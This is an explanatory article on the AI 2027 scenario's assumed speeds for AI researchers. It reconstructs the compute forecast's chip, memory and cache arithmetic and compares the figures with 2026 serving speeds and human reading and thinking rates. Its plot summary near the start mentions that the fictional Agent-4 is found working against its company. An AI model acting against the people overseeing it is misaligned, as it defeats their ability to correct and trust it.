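# How fast AI researchers think in the AI 2027 scenario: the assumed speed multiples, their derivation and the criticisms

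## What AI 2027 says about the speed of its AI researchers

*AI 2027* is a scenario about the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence. It tells a story month by month from mid-2025 and includes figures. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

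AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company some months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain trains a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each to speed up the research that leads to the next. In March 2027 Agent-3 becomes what AI 2027 calls a superhuman coder, meaning it does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies. By September Agent-4 does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher. That month OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into an ending where OpenBrain slows down and a "race" ending where it carries on and by December 2027 has an AI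 much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 attributes this rapid progress, nine months from a very good coder, partly to the size and speed of the AI workforce. Two supplements provide the numbers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much hardware the leading company will have and, from that, how many copies of a model it can run and how fast each will go. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how much such a workforce would speed up research.

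### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"Thirty times faster than a human" can mean several things, and the scenario and its supplements use more than one of them.

Thinking speed is how fast one copy of a model produces its chain of reasoning, relative to an assumed human rate of 10 words per second. A model that produces 300 words of reasoning per second therefore has a thinking speed of 30x. Task speed is how many times faster than a human the AI finishes the same piece of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their milestones by task speed. Their full definition of a superhuman coder is a system that the company could run as 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent would finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's top coder needs. They add that the agents do not necessarily "write or 'think' at 30x the speed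 of humans".

Parallel copies are separate streams of work that a model runs at the same time. More copies get more jobs done per day but don't make any one copy think faster.

The progress multiplier is the measure least closely tied to the speed of any single AI. It compares how fast a company would improve its algorithms with and without using AI in its research. If one week with AI brings as much improvement as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. It covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to run, but excludes progress from using more computing power, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress so far. The multiplier is also relative to the pace of research without AI. In an example in *AI 2027*, human researchers halve the cost of training a model of a given quality each year. A multiplier of 100 would then bring a halving every 3.65 days,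 but only for weeks or months, until the easy gains ran out.

A hypothetical example shows how the four measures differ. Suppose that improving a training method takes a human ten hours of coding, followed by a ten-hour experiment, and that the company has chips for only one experiment at a time. An AI with a thinking speed of 30x takes over the coding. It would finish in 20 minutes if it needed as many words of reasoning as the human, but suppose it needs three times as many because it tries more approaches that fail. It then takes an hour, so its task speed is 10x. Running 100 copies in parallel produces 100 finished pieces of code in that hour, but doesn't produce any of them sooner. The experiment still takes ten hours, so a full round of research takes 11 hours instead of 20. The progress multiplier is therefore about 1.8, unless the spare copies find a way to get more out of each experiment.

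### The published figures

In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treats this workforce as equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up by 30x. According to a footnote, the Agent-3 copies run at 30x human thinking speed and take up 6% of the company's computing power. The scenario therefore uses 30x for both the thinking speed of one copy and the task speed of one "coder", which consists of several copies working together, though the two speeds need not be equal.

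By June there are 250,000 copies. A chart beside the text plots speed against number of copies and marks two points, 200,000 copies at 30x and 300,000 at 50x. The text itself doesn't give a speed for June.

OpenBrain reaches the higher speed, about 50x, in September, when it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4. *AI 2027* says that within this group "a year passes every week". Seven days at 50x is 350 days, about two weeks short of a year. This is how much thinking each copy does without interruption, regardless of how many copies run in parallel. It is also a calendar year, with no nights or weekends off. The 168 hours in a week become 8,400 hours of thinking at 50x, which would take someone who works 2,000 hours a year more than four years.

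The speeds keep rising in the race ending of AI 2027. In October the Agent-4 copies work at 60x, and in November 400,000 copies of Agent-5 replace them. In December the officials with access to Agent-5 find it equivalent to the best employee anyone has ever had, working at 100x speed, a figure that sounds more like task speed than thinking speed. By mid-2028 a century has passed within the Agent-5 collective in six months, which works out to 200x.

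The scenario's website also has a side panel with forecasts for each point in the story. In a comment on the scenario, one reader quoted 50,000 agents thinking at 15x for September 2026 and 330,000 at 57x for October 2027. The October figures fit the race ending's 300,000 researchers at 60x, assuming the numbers were rounded for the prose. The September 2026 figures don't appear in the prose and are the only ones in the table below whose date has passed.

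The supplements mostly give speeds in tokens per second. A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

| Date | Source | Parallel copies | Speed of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Side panel, as a reader quoted it | 50,000 | 15x |
| January–March 2027 | Dean, quarterly table | 300,000 | 230 tokens per second |
| March 2027 | *AI 2027* | 200,000 (Agent-3) | 30x |
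| April–June 2027 | Dean, quarterly table | 400,000 | 290 tokens per second |
| June 2027 | *AI 2027* | 250,000 (Agent-3) | none in the prose |
| July–September 2027 | Dean, quarterly table | 500,000 | 360 tokens per second |
| September 2027 | *AI 2027* | 300,000 (Agent-4) | about 50x |
| October 2027 | AI 2027, race ending | 300,000 (Agent-4) | 60x |
| October 2027 | Side panel, as a reader quoted it | 330,000 | 57x |
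| November 2027 | AI 2027, race ending | 400,000 (Agent-5) | none in the prose |
| October–December 2027 | Dean, quarterly table | 600,000 | 430 tokens per second |
| End of 2027 | Dean, summary | about 1 million | 50x (500 words per second) |
| 2027, average | Dean, running text | about 300,000 | about 20x |
| 2027, no month | Kokotajlo and Lifland | 200,000 | about 400 tokens per second |

These figures do not all agree. A token is shorter than a word on average, so a rate in tokens per second can be roughly compared with a rate in words per second by treating it as an upper limit. Measured against 10 words per second, Dean's 230 tokens per second for early 2027 is at most 23x, while the scenario has 30x. His 360 tokens per second for the third quarter is at most 36x, while the scenario has 50x. However, he has half again as many copies as the scenario in the first quarter and two thirds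 more in the third, so the total output is much closer. His first-quarter total is 69 million tokens per second, and the scenario's total for March is 60 million words per second.

Dean's figures for the end of 2027 are less consistent. His quarterly table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or 258 million tokens per second in all. His summary gives a million copies at 500 words per second, or 500 million words per second. Both are supposed to run on 6% of the company's computing power, but the summary's total is about twice the table's, and more than twice once words are converted to tokens. In the running text, he gives an average for 2027 of about 300,000 copies at around 20x. The four quarters in his table average 450,000 copies at about 330 tokens per second, so the average in the text fits only the first quarter.

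Kokotajlo and Lifland assume 200,000 copies, the same number as the scenario has in March 2027, and likewise count them as 50,000 agents at 30x human speed, explicitly measured by tasks finished. But they are describing superhuman AI researchers, which the scenario doesn't reach until August 2027. In the scenario, this workforce consists of superhuman coders, and OpenBrain has a larger and faster one by the time Agent-4 arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that the copies run on 5% of a stock equivalent to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips, instead of 6%. They mention that a small number of specialised chips might run a smaller population of AIs at up to about 2,000 tokens per second, five times the main rate.

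### How much confidence the authors placed in them

AI 2027 does not present these numbers as firm. In the status labels on each section of his forecast, Dean describes the sections on how many chips the world will make and who will own them as relatively informed and independent of the scenario. He describes the later sections, which include the copies and speeds, as "far more conditional on the rapid AI capabilities progression" that the story assumes. He is therefore not predicting these workforces if AI research does not take off in 2027.

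Dean labels the section on copies and speeds "uncertain but informed", but its speeds start from the 6% of computing power that goes into running the AI researchers. That figure comes from the preceding section, which he labels "a best guess not an informed forecast", and the speeds can't be better founded than it is. He also introduces his chosen balance between many copies and fast copies with the words "we naively speculate".

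Kokotajlo and Lifland also acknowledge that their figure of 200,000 copies depends on other guesses, including ones about the model's size and hardware delays. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the whole takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

In a box placed at the end of 2026, AI 2027 explains why its authors' uncertainty increases substantially from there on. Up to that point, they mostly extended straight trendlines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI begins to accelerate AI research in the story, and the authors raised their trendlines to account for this, which they describe as inherently much less predictable. They thought it plausible that the developments of 2027 would go up to about five times slower or faster than they wrote them. All but one pair of the figures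 in the table are for 2027 or later.

When the authors posted *AI 2027* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, their median dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. They therefore thought such a system more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it, although 2027 was close to the single most likely year. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario's website to prevent misunderstandings on this point.

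Lifland described how the figures got into the story in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Dean, who worked on the project part-time, did the compute forecast. Much of that work came early, and the team "basically just ported" it into the scenario. The takeoff forecast came later and served mainly to explain reasoning already in the story, though it did inform the spacing of the milestones. Lifland also said the team aimed for a story as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They wrote down what they thought most likely on the most important points, but had to fill in many specifics that they knew were individually improbable. He did not say whether a figure like 200,000 copies was one of those specifics, but its precision suggests that it was.

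According to Lifland, the team could adjust the compute numbers a bit after writing the scenario without much effect on the rest, whereas making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. If he is right, the plot would survive a correction from 30x to 20x, but his remark doesn't cover a correction by a factor of ten.

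## How the speeds were calculated from chips and model size

Dean publishes his inputs, two extreme cases and the final speeds, but not the intermediate steps of the calculation. The inputs are detailed enough to reconstruct those steps.

### Why more copies mean slower copies

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read from memory both the model's weights, the learned numbers also called parameters, and the KV cache, the stored record of the text so far. This reading often takes longer than the arithmetic, so the limit on speed is memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move from memory to its processors per second. Dean therefore measures hardware by bandwidth here, although he uses processing performance in the rest of his forecast.

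In each round, the chips read one set of weights once and use it to produce the next token for every copy of the model, so adding a copy takes little extra time. But each copy works on its own text and has its own cache, and the chips have to read every cache in each round. Each added copy therefore slows the others down a little.

A company can also speed up copies by splitting one set of weights across several chips, so that each chip has less to read per token. But those chips then can't each hold a separate set of weights and serve a full load of copies from it.

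### The inputs

Dean assumes OpenBrain has hardware equivalent to 7 million Nvidia H100 chips in the first quarter of 2027. The 6% used to run AI researchers equals roughly 400,000 H100s. He converts these into 4,000 chips of a kind he expects the leading company to design for itself by then. Each would have 100 times the processing performance of an H100 and 200 times its bandwidth, or 720 terabytes (TB) per second. It would hold 17.8 TB of memory and cost about $600,000.

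He estimates the model's size from its training computation, which he expects to be about 1,000 times GPT-4's. He multiplies an estimate of 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o by the square root of 1,000 and gets 10 trillion, a generous rounding of the actual product, 6.3 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, 10 trillion parameters take up 5 TB.

The 10 trillion parameters are "dense-equivalent". A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse one (a "mixture of experts") uses only some of them. Dean converts sparse models into dense ones that cost about the same to run. In his example, a sparse model with 20 trillion parameters, of which 2.5 trillion are active for each token, counts as a dense model with 10 trillion.

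He assumes that each copy keeps track of 20,000 tokens of text on average. For a model with 250 layers, each working with 50,000 numbers per token, he calculates a cache of about 25 gigabytes (GB) per copy. This includes a tenfold reduction from a common technique that lets parts of the model share cache entries.

### From the inputs to 230 tokens per second

A single formula connects these quantities:

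speed = *nB* / (*W* + *bK*)

Here *n* is the number of chips in a group that shares one set of weights, *B* the bandwidth of each chip, *W* the size of the weights, *b* the number of copies the group serves, and *K* the size of one copy's cache. The numerator is the amount of data the group can read per second, and the denominator is the amount it must read to advance every copy by one token.

Dean works through two extremes for 1,000 chips. In the first, every chip has its own set of weights and runs as many copies as its memory can hold. After the weights and a reserve of 1.8 TB, each chip has room for 11 TB of caches, enough for 440 copies. In each round, the chip generates one token for every copy. This requires reading 16 TB, which takes 1/45 of a second, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. In the second extreme, ten chips share one set of weights and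 serve only ten copies. Together they read about 5.3 TB per round, so the 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times faster than in the first case, but the total output is about 15 times smaller.

The published figure for early 2027 lies between these extremes. With four chips to a group and 300 copies per group, the weights take up 5 TB and the caches 7.5 TB. Four chips read 2,880 TB per second, and dividing by 12.5 gives 230 tokens per second. The 4,000 chips form 1,000 such groups, which makes 300,000 copies. This is a reconstruction, since Dean doesn't give his group sizes, but no other group size gives 230 for that many copies on that many chips. Keeping the number of groups at 1,000 also comes close to his figures for the rest of the year:

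| Quarter of 2027 | Chips per group | Copies per group | Weights | Speed by the formula | Dean's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 300 | 5 TB | 230 | 230 |
| Second | 6 | 400 | 5 TB | 288 | 290 |
| Third | 8 | 500 | 2.5 TB | 384 | 360 |
| Fourth | 10 | 600 | 1 TB | 450 | 430 |

The weights shrink because Dean expects OpenBrain to get the same abilities from smaller models, down to 2 trillion parameters by the end of the year. The fit in the last two rows depends on the cache staying at 25 GB. A smaller model would normally have a smaller cache too, so his late-2027 speeds may be lower than his other assumptions allow.

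The higher figure in his summary for the end of 2027, a million copies at 500 words per second, needs more memory bandwidth than the chips have if each copy's cache takes up 25 GB. Reading a million caches 500 times a second takes 12.5 million TB per second, before counting the model's weights, and 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million.

Dean chose 300,000 copies because he guesses that OpenBrain will value speed and the number of copies about equally. With the same groups of four chips, the company could instead run 100,000 copies at 384 tokens per second or a million at 96.

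Commercial prices give some evidence on this preference. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) modelled the cost of serving language models at different speeds and compared the results with what providers offered. The two matched if the value of a token to customers rose with roughly the cube of the speed at which it arrived. If OpenBrain had the same preference, the best choice under the formula would be about 67,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. But many paying customers are waiting for an answer, and a company whose AIs work around the clock may care less about delay.

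### Changing the inputs

The checks in this part are not Dean's. They keep 300,000 copies in 1,000 groups and change one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| None | 230 |
| 6.3 trillion parameters instead of 10 trillion | 270 |
| Sparse model with 20 trillion parameters in all | 165 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 4-bit | 115 |
| Nvidia B200 chips instead of in-house chips | 102 |
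| 100,000 tokens of text per copy | 68 |
| 200,000 tokens of text per copy | 36, if the caches fitted in memory |

The length of the text matters most. Even at 20,000 tokens, the caches account for 60% of what the chips read, and they grow in proportion to the text. At 200,000 tokens, the caches of 300,000 copies take up 75 petabytes (PB, thousands of terabytes), more than the 71 PB that all 4,000 chips together can hold. An average of 20,000 tokens also looks short for an AI doing research. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts up to a million tokens, though that is a maximum, not an average.

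Compressing the caches better would help a lot. Erdil describes a method that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses to summarize each token as a vector of 512 numbers in each layer. Dean's model stores 10,000 numbers per token in each layer. If OpenBrain made its caches ten times smaller, 200,000 tokens would need no more memory or bandwidth than 20,000 do in his calculation. DeepSeek's method requires more arithmetic, though.

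The memory figure is doubtful. In a footnote, Dean describes the in-house chip as having 360 memory stacks of 24 GB each, which makes 8.6 TB, about half of the 17.8 TB he uses. The 230 tokens per second would still be possible, because a group of four chips only needs room for 12.5 TB, but the extreme of 440 copies would not fit on one chip.

The in-house chips roughly double the calculated speed, because they have much more bandwidth relative to their processing performance than the B200, an Nvidia chip that Dean expected to be widely used in 2025 and 2026. Dean expected most of the company's chips in 2027 to come from Nvidia, with its own designs only beginning to appear that year. His speed estimate for the first quarter therefore assumes that enough of these new chips will be ready almost as soon as the year starts.

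The formula ignores how fast the chips can do arithmetic. A dense model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second need 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 16-bit precision, 400,000 H100-equivalents can do 4 × 10²⁰, less than a third of that. Each halving of the precision roughly doubles the rate, so at 4 bits the chips could do 1.6 × 10²¹, and the copies would use 86% of this theoretical peak. Erdil assumes that chips sustain at most 70% of their peak in practice, which would limit the copies to about 187 tokens per second.

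The sparse model from Dean's example needs only a quarter of the arithmetic, so arithmetic is no longer a problem. But with 300 copies in a group, at least one copy is using nearly every part of the model, so the chips have to read all 20 trillion parameters. This gives the 165 tokens per second shown in the table. Neither version of the model reaches 230 tokens per second on this hardware, though both come within a third of it.

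### Delays between chips

Chips that share one set of weights have to exchange partial results before they can continue. Dean assumed that these exchanges take no significant time and was relatively confident that accounting for them would not change his results much. Erdil, however, concludes that in large-scale serving these delays limit the speed of a single copy more than memory bandwidth does.

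Erdil counts four exchanges per layer in a standard dense model. With Dean's 250 layers, that is 1,000 exchanges per token, one after another. At 230 tokens per second, each token takes 4.3 milliseconds, all spent reading memory. By Erdil's simplest estimate, each exchange among four chips takes two microseconds, which adds two milliseconds per token and lowers the speed to about 158 tokens per second. A more detailed estimate, which Erdil derives from Nvidia's communication software, gives eight microseconds per exchange and a speed of about 81. Dean's fast extreme slows down more because it spreads the weights over ten chips. Even the simple estimate lowers it from 1,350 tokens per second to about 200.

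These delays apply to H100 systems, and a chip designed for fast inference could have shorter ones. Such delays explain why buying more hardware can't make a model arbitrarily fast. As a group of chips grows, each chip has less to read but the exchanges between them take longer, and beyond a certain size, adding chips slows the model down. Erdil finds that the top speed of dense models is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their size. Providers using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, at about 400 tokens per second in 2024. By the square-root rule, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would have run at about 11 tokens per second.

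Dean also leaves out speculative decoding, which would support his estimate. In this technique, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping the guesses up to the first one it rejects. The output has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil calculates that this doubles the speed of a model with 405 billion parameters at about the same cost. A doubling would raise the range from 81–158 to about 160–320, with Dean's 230 near the middle. However, the rejected guesses require extra arithmetic, and a dense model of this size leaves no spare computing capacity for it.

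### Serving speeds in 2026

The scenario's side panel had copies thinking at 15x in September 2026. That is 150 words per second, or somewhat more than 150 tokens.

Two leading models came out that month, and neither was close to this at its standard speed. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's model at 45 to 49 tokens per second, depending on how much effort the user asks for (*GPT-6 Astra*). It measured Anthropic's model at 55 to 69 (*Claude Fable 5.1*). DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, reached 78, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. These speeds are at most 5x to 8x human thinking speed.

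But the standard speed is a commercial choice. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* describes how leading companies now sell the same model at several speeds, from slow batch processing to fast modes. The price list in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If Fable 5.2's standard speed is similar to its predecessor's, the fast mode produces up to about 155 tokens per second, almost exactly the side panel's figure.

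OpenAI went further in August, when its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could run at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. That mode uses chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026) reports that by October GPT-6 Astra also had an Ultrafast mode, which ran on ordinary Nvidia chips at up to eight times the standard speed. Eight times the measured rate would be 360 to 390 tokens per second. So by September 2026 a leading company could run single copies of a leading model well above 15x, and above the 230 tokens per second that Dean expected for early 2027.

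Generating more tokens per second did not speed up whole tasks by the same factor. Cerebras (2026) compared the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the fast one was 5.6 times faster on a sample of professional tasks, such as work on legal and financial documents, and 6.9 times faster on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test.

Cerebras gets its speed by keeping the weights in memory directly beside the processors. One wafer reads 21,000 TB per second, almost 30 times as much as Dean's in-house chip, but it holds only 44 GB, so a large model has to be split across many wafers. Each wafer stores a few layers and passes its result to the next, which avoids most of the data exchanges that slow down groups of ordinary chips. In May 2026, Cerebras served Kimi K2.6, a sparse model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens per second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras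 says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model*.

Dean also forecast these chips, projecting a 2027 wafer with 34,000 TB per second of memory bandwidth and 72 GB of memory. Cerebras's next system, the CS-4, already has 43,000 TB per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras’s Next Generation CS-4*, but its memory is still 44 GB, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Cerebras claims that the CS-4 can run models with more than 50 trillion parameters at over 1,000 tokens per second. If so, even a model as large as the one Dean assumed could run much faster than he expected.

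Wafers have so little memory that running many copies on them is very expensive. Dean's 25 GB cache for a single copy would fill more than half of a wafer's memory, so the caches of 300,000 copies would need about 170,000 wafers. At his price of $2 million to $3 million each, those wafers would cost at least $340 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for his 4,000 in-house chips. Smaller caches would narrow the gap, but wafers are better suited to the small, very fast population that Kokotajlo and Lifland mention than to the main workforce.

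The 2026 speeds also come from models that may be much smaller than Dean's. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters would use about 200 times as many. If OpenBrain's model were as sparse as DeepSeek's, the number of copies that could run at a given speed would depend largely on the size of the caches and hardly at all on the amount of arithmetic.

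Public services show how fast one copy can run, but not how many copies run at that speed. OpenAI opened the 750-token mode only to selected customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew, which suggests that in August 2026 it could not yet run very many copies that fast.

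## Whether tokens per second measure thinking speed

Dean's calculation gives a speed in tokens per second, while AI 2027 describes AI researchers who finish their work 30 times faster than humans. Converting the first into the second requires four assumptions: that people think at 10 words per second, that a token is about a word, that a model's token holds as much thought as a person's word, and that faster thinking shortens the work in proportion. Each assumption could be wrong independently of the others, and some errors would make the estimated speedup too high while others would make it too low.

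### Ten words per second

The human baseline comes from Dean, who gives no derivation for it. It is well above the speeds at which people read or speak. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, or about four per second, and fiction at 260, and read aloud at 183. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) report that an advanced typist manages 120 words per minute and that the recommended pace for narrating a presentation is 160.

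Inner speech is closer to thinking than reading is, but harder to time. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) found that people produced full sentences faster in their heads than aloud, since they didn't have to move their lips and tongue. The difference may be small. In the three counting experiments of *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in their heads, but they got further silently than aloud in the same time in only one experiment.

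But much inner speech doesn't come in full sentences. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) describes a range from expanded inner speech, which keeps the grammar and sound of spoken language, to a condensed form that keeps little besides the meaning. One inner word can then stand for a whole spoken sentence. Some adults report little or no inner speech. Ten words per second is only a guess at how much text it would take to write out one second of thought, though it might be a reasonable one.

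The choice makes a large difference to the multiple. Here is what 400 tokens per second, the rate in the takeoff forecast, amounts to against each baseline:

| Human baseline | Words per second | Multiple at 0.75 words per token | Multiple at one word per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 2.0 | 150x | 200x |
| Narration | 2.7 | 113x | 150x |
| Reading aloud | 3.1 | 98x | 131x |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 4.0 | 76x | 101x |
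| Silent reading, fiction | 4.3 | 69x | 92x |
| Dean's assumption | 10 | 30x | 40x |

Dean's baseline is therefore cautious. Any of the measured rates would make the AIs look at least twice as fast.

Zheng and Meister offer a baseline in bits instead of words. They estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The resemblance to 10 words per second is a coincidence. English carries only about one bit per letter, because readers can predict most of what comes next, so a five-letter word carries about 5 bits. Their typist produces two words, or 10 bits, per second. Ten words per second would be 50 bits per second, which is at the top of their estimates for other activities. Those range from 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognizing objects.

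Such a rate counts only the choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). It leaves out ideas that a programmer considers and drops. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. That exception matters little for AI research, which is mostly deliberate thought.

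By the same standard, most of a reasoning model's output wouldn't count either. Dean assumed eight tokens of reasoning for each token of answer when estimating how OpenAI's staff used its models in 2024. At that ratio, a model running at 400 tokens per second delivers about 33 words of finished text per second, 17 times as much as the typist. The typist is only copying a manuscript, which is much faster than composing one.

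### Words per token

A common rule of thumb for English is that a token is about three quarters of a word. At that rate, the 400 tokens per second that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume equal 300 words per second, which is 30x if humans think at 10 words per second. If they used this conversion, their 200,000 copies at 400 tokens per second and the scenario's 200,000 copies at 30x are the same workforce in different units.

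Dean's figures fit less well. At 0.75 words per token, his 230 tokens per second for early 2027 come to only 17x. But he assumes 300,000 copies, and fewer copies on the same chips would each run faster. With 200,000 copies, his method gives 288 tokens per second, which is 29x if every token counts as a word and 22x at 0.75. So the scenario's 30x may have come from Dean's method with tokens counted as words, while the takeoff forecast converted tokens to words. This would explain part of the mismatch between the two supplements, but it is a conjecture from the numbers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their 30x by finished tasks, so the match could be a coincidence.

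### How much thought a token holds

In an older post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil criticized a cruder version of the comparison in AI 2027. According to that argument, AIs must think many orders of magnitude faster than people because a chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while a synapse in the brain typically fires 1 to 100 times per second.

Erdil replied that nothing useful happens in one tick. On an Nvidia A100, a matrix multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds, and a typical language model does about 200 of them in a row for each token. That adds up to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second, which he considered close to human reading speed. Leading models can now run many times faster, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on the 50 tokens per second figure.

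He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that a leading model at the time needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. With as much computation as a brain, such a model could therefore produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. In his view, a model writing 50 tokens per second was not thinking faster than a human in any meaningful sense, because it used far less computation per second than a brain.

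Agent-3 does better on this measure, though not 30 times better. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹³ operations per token. At 230 tokens per second, each copy does about 5 times as much computation as Erdil's estimate for the brain, and at 400 tokens per second, about 8 times as much. The sparse model in Dean's example uses 2.5 trillion parameters per token, so a copy running at 230 tokens per second roughly matches Erdil's estimate.

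However, computation is a poor measure of thought when algorithms improve quickly. Dean expects a smaller model by the end of 2027, and each copy would do less than half as much computation per second as in the first quarter, even though it would be superintelligent. By Erdil's measure, the AIs would think more slowly as they became far better researchers. One commenter on the post similarly objected that a different process might produce the brain's results with much less computation. Erdil accepted that differences in software complicate the comparison, but still thought comparing computation was more informative than comparing the time per token.

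In the comments, Erdil added that speed tends to fall as systems become more general. A calculator is faster than GPT-4 but can only do arithmetic. GPT-3.5 wrote tokens faster than GPT-4, yet he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a hard problem. He also said that chess programs in 1997 could match the best humans on ordinary computers, but only with orders of magnitude more time per move. The first AI able to do AI research might be similarly slow, whereas in AI 2027 the first superhuman coder already works at 30x.

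Other commenters still expected future AIs to think much faster than people. One argued that a processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimeter and the brain about 0.01, so the brain's computations could run far faster on silicon if engineers managed to implement them there. Another proposed comparing humans and AIs only on tasks that both can do, where language models were already 10 to 100 times faster. This commenter expected a similar advantage in research once models were capable of it, unless they needed extensive search to do it.

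Erdil agreed that AIs can think faster than humans, but he disputed that the gap is seven orders of magnitude and that raw speed makes it obvious that AIs will accelerate history. AI 2027's multiples of 30 to 50 are far smaller than the gap he disputed. His point about quality still applies to them, because 300 words of reasoning per second match the thinking of 30 human researchers only if the words are as good.

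### Reasoning that isn't text

A token count could also understate how much Agent-3 thinks. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain adds a "higher-bandwidth thought process", called neuralese, to the model's written chain of reasoning in March 2027. An ordinary language model does a great deal of calculation for each token, but then has to reduce the result to a single token. With neuralese, the model can instead pass on its internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers.

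One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. The model in Dean's calculation works with 50,000 numbers per token in each layer. If each number takes 4 bits, that is 200,000 bits, about 12,000 times as much. Most of that may be redundant, so each step doesn't necessarily hold thousands of times as much thought.

Steps per second would still measure how fast the hardware runs the model. One of Dean's tables gives the speeds in "forward passes" per second. A forward pass is one complete run through the model, which normally produces one token. But a step in neuralese doesn't correspond to any particular number of words. *AI 2027* gives Agent-3 a speed of 30x human thinking without adjusting for the new way of reasoning.

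### From faster thinking to finished work

The 30x speed of AI 2027's superhuman coder refers to finished tasks. Reaching that milestone therefore depends on how many tokens a task takes, how many attempts fail, and how long the AI waits for its tools, rather than on how anyone counts words.

How long an AI takes to finish a task can depend far more on how many tokens it writes than on how fast it writes them. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive, compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The newer version wrote slightly more slowly, at 58 tokens per second instead of 66, but reached the same performance at about a tenth of the cost. Since both versions cost about the same per second, the newer one presumably needed about a tenth of the time. Lifland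 and Jurkovic caution that this improvement was unusually large.

They also drew on data from METR, an organization that times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. In early 2025, the AIs were about 5 times faster than the humans on average. This is close to the thinking speed of a model writing 58 to 66 tokens per second, which is about 4x to 7x, depending on the conversion.

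However, the people in METR's comparison were often new to the code they worked on. When METR gave them problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's staff. If that held for the other tasks, an AI 5 times faster than these people would at best match someone who knew the code well, and might be several times slower. A superhuman coder has to be 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, who knows the code. Lifland expected familiarity to matter less on long projects, where a newcomer has time to learn.

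On RE-Bench, the AIs of early 2025 had no clear speed advantage. Human experts reached a median score of 0.66 in eight hours. The best AI result, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 0.6, counting the best of several attempts within a 16-hour time budget. Those attempts could run in parallel, which would shorten the wait. The agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times per hour, compared with 3.4 times for the humans, so they went through the cycle of trying and checking about ten times as fast. But they learned less from each round, and much of their performance came from small changes to the starting settings.

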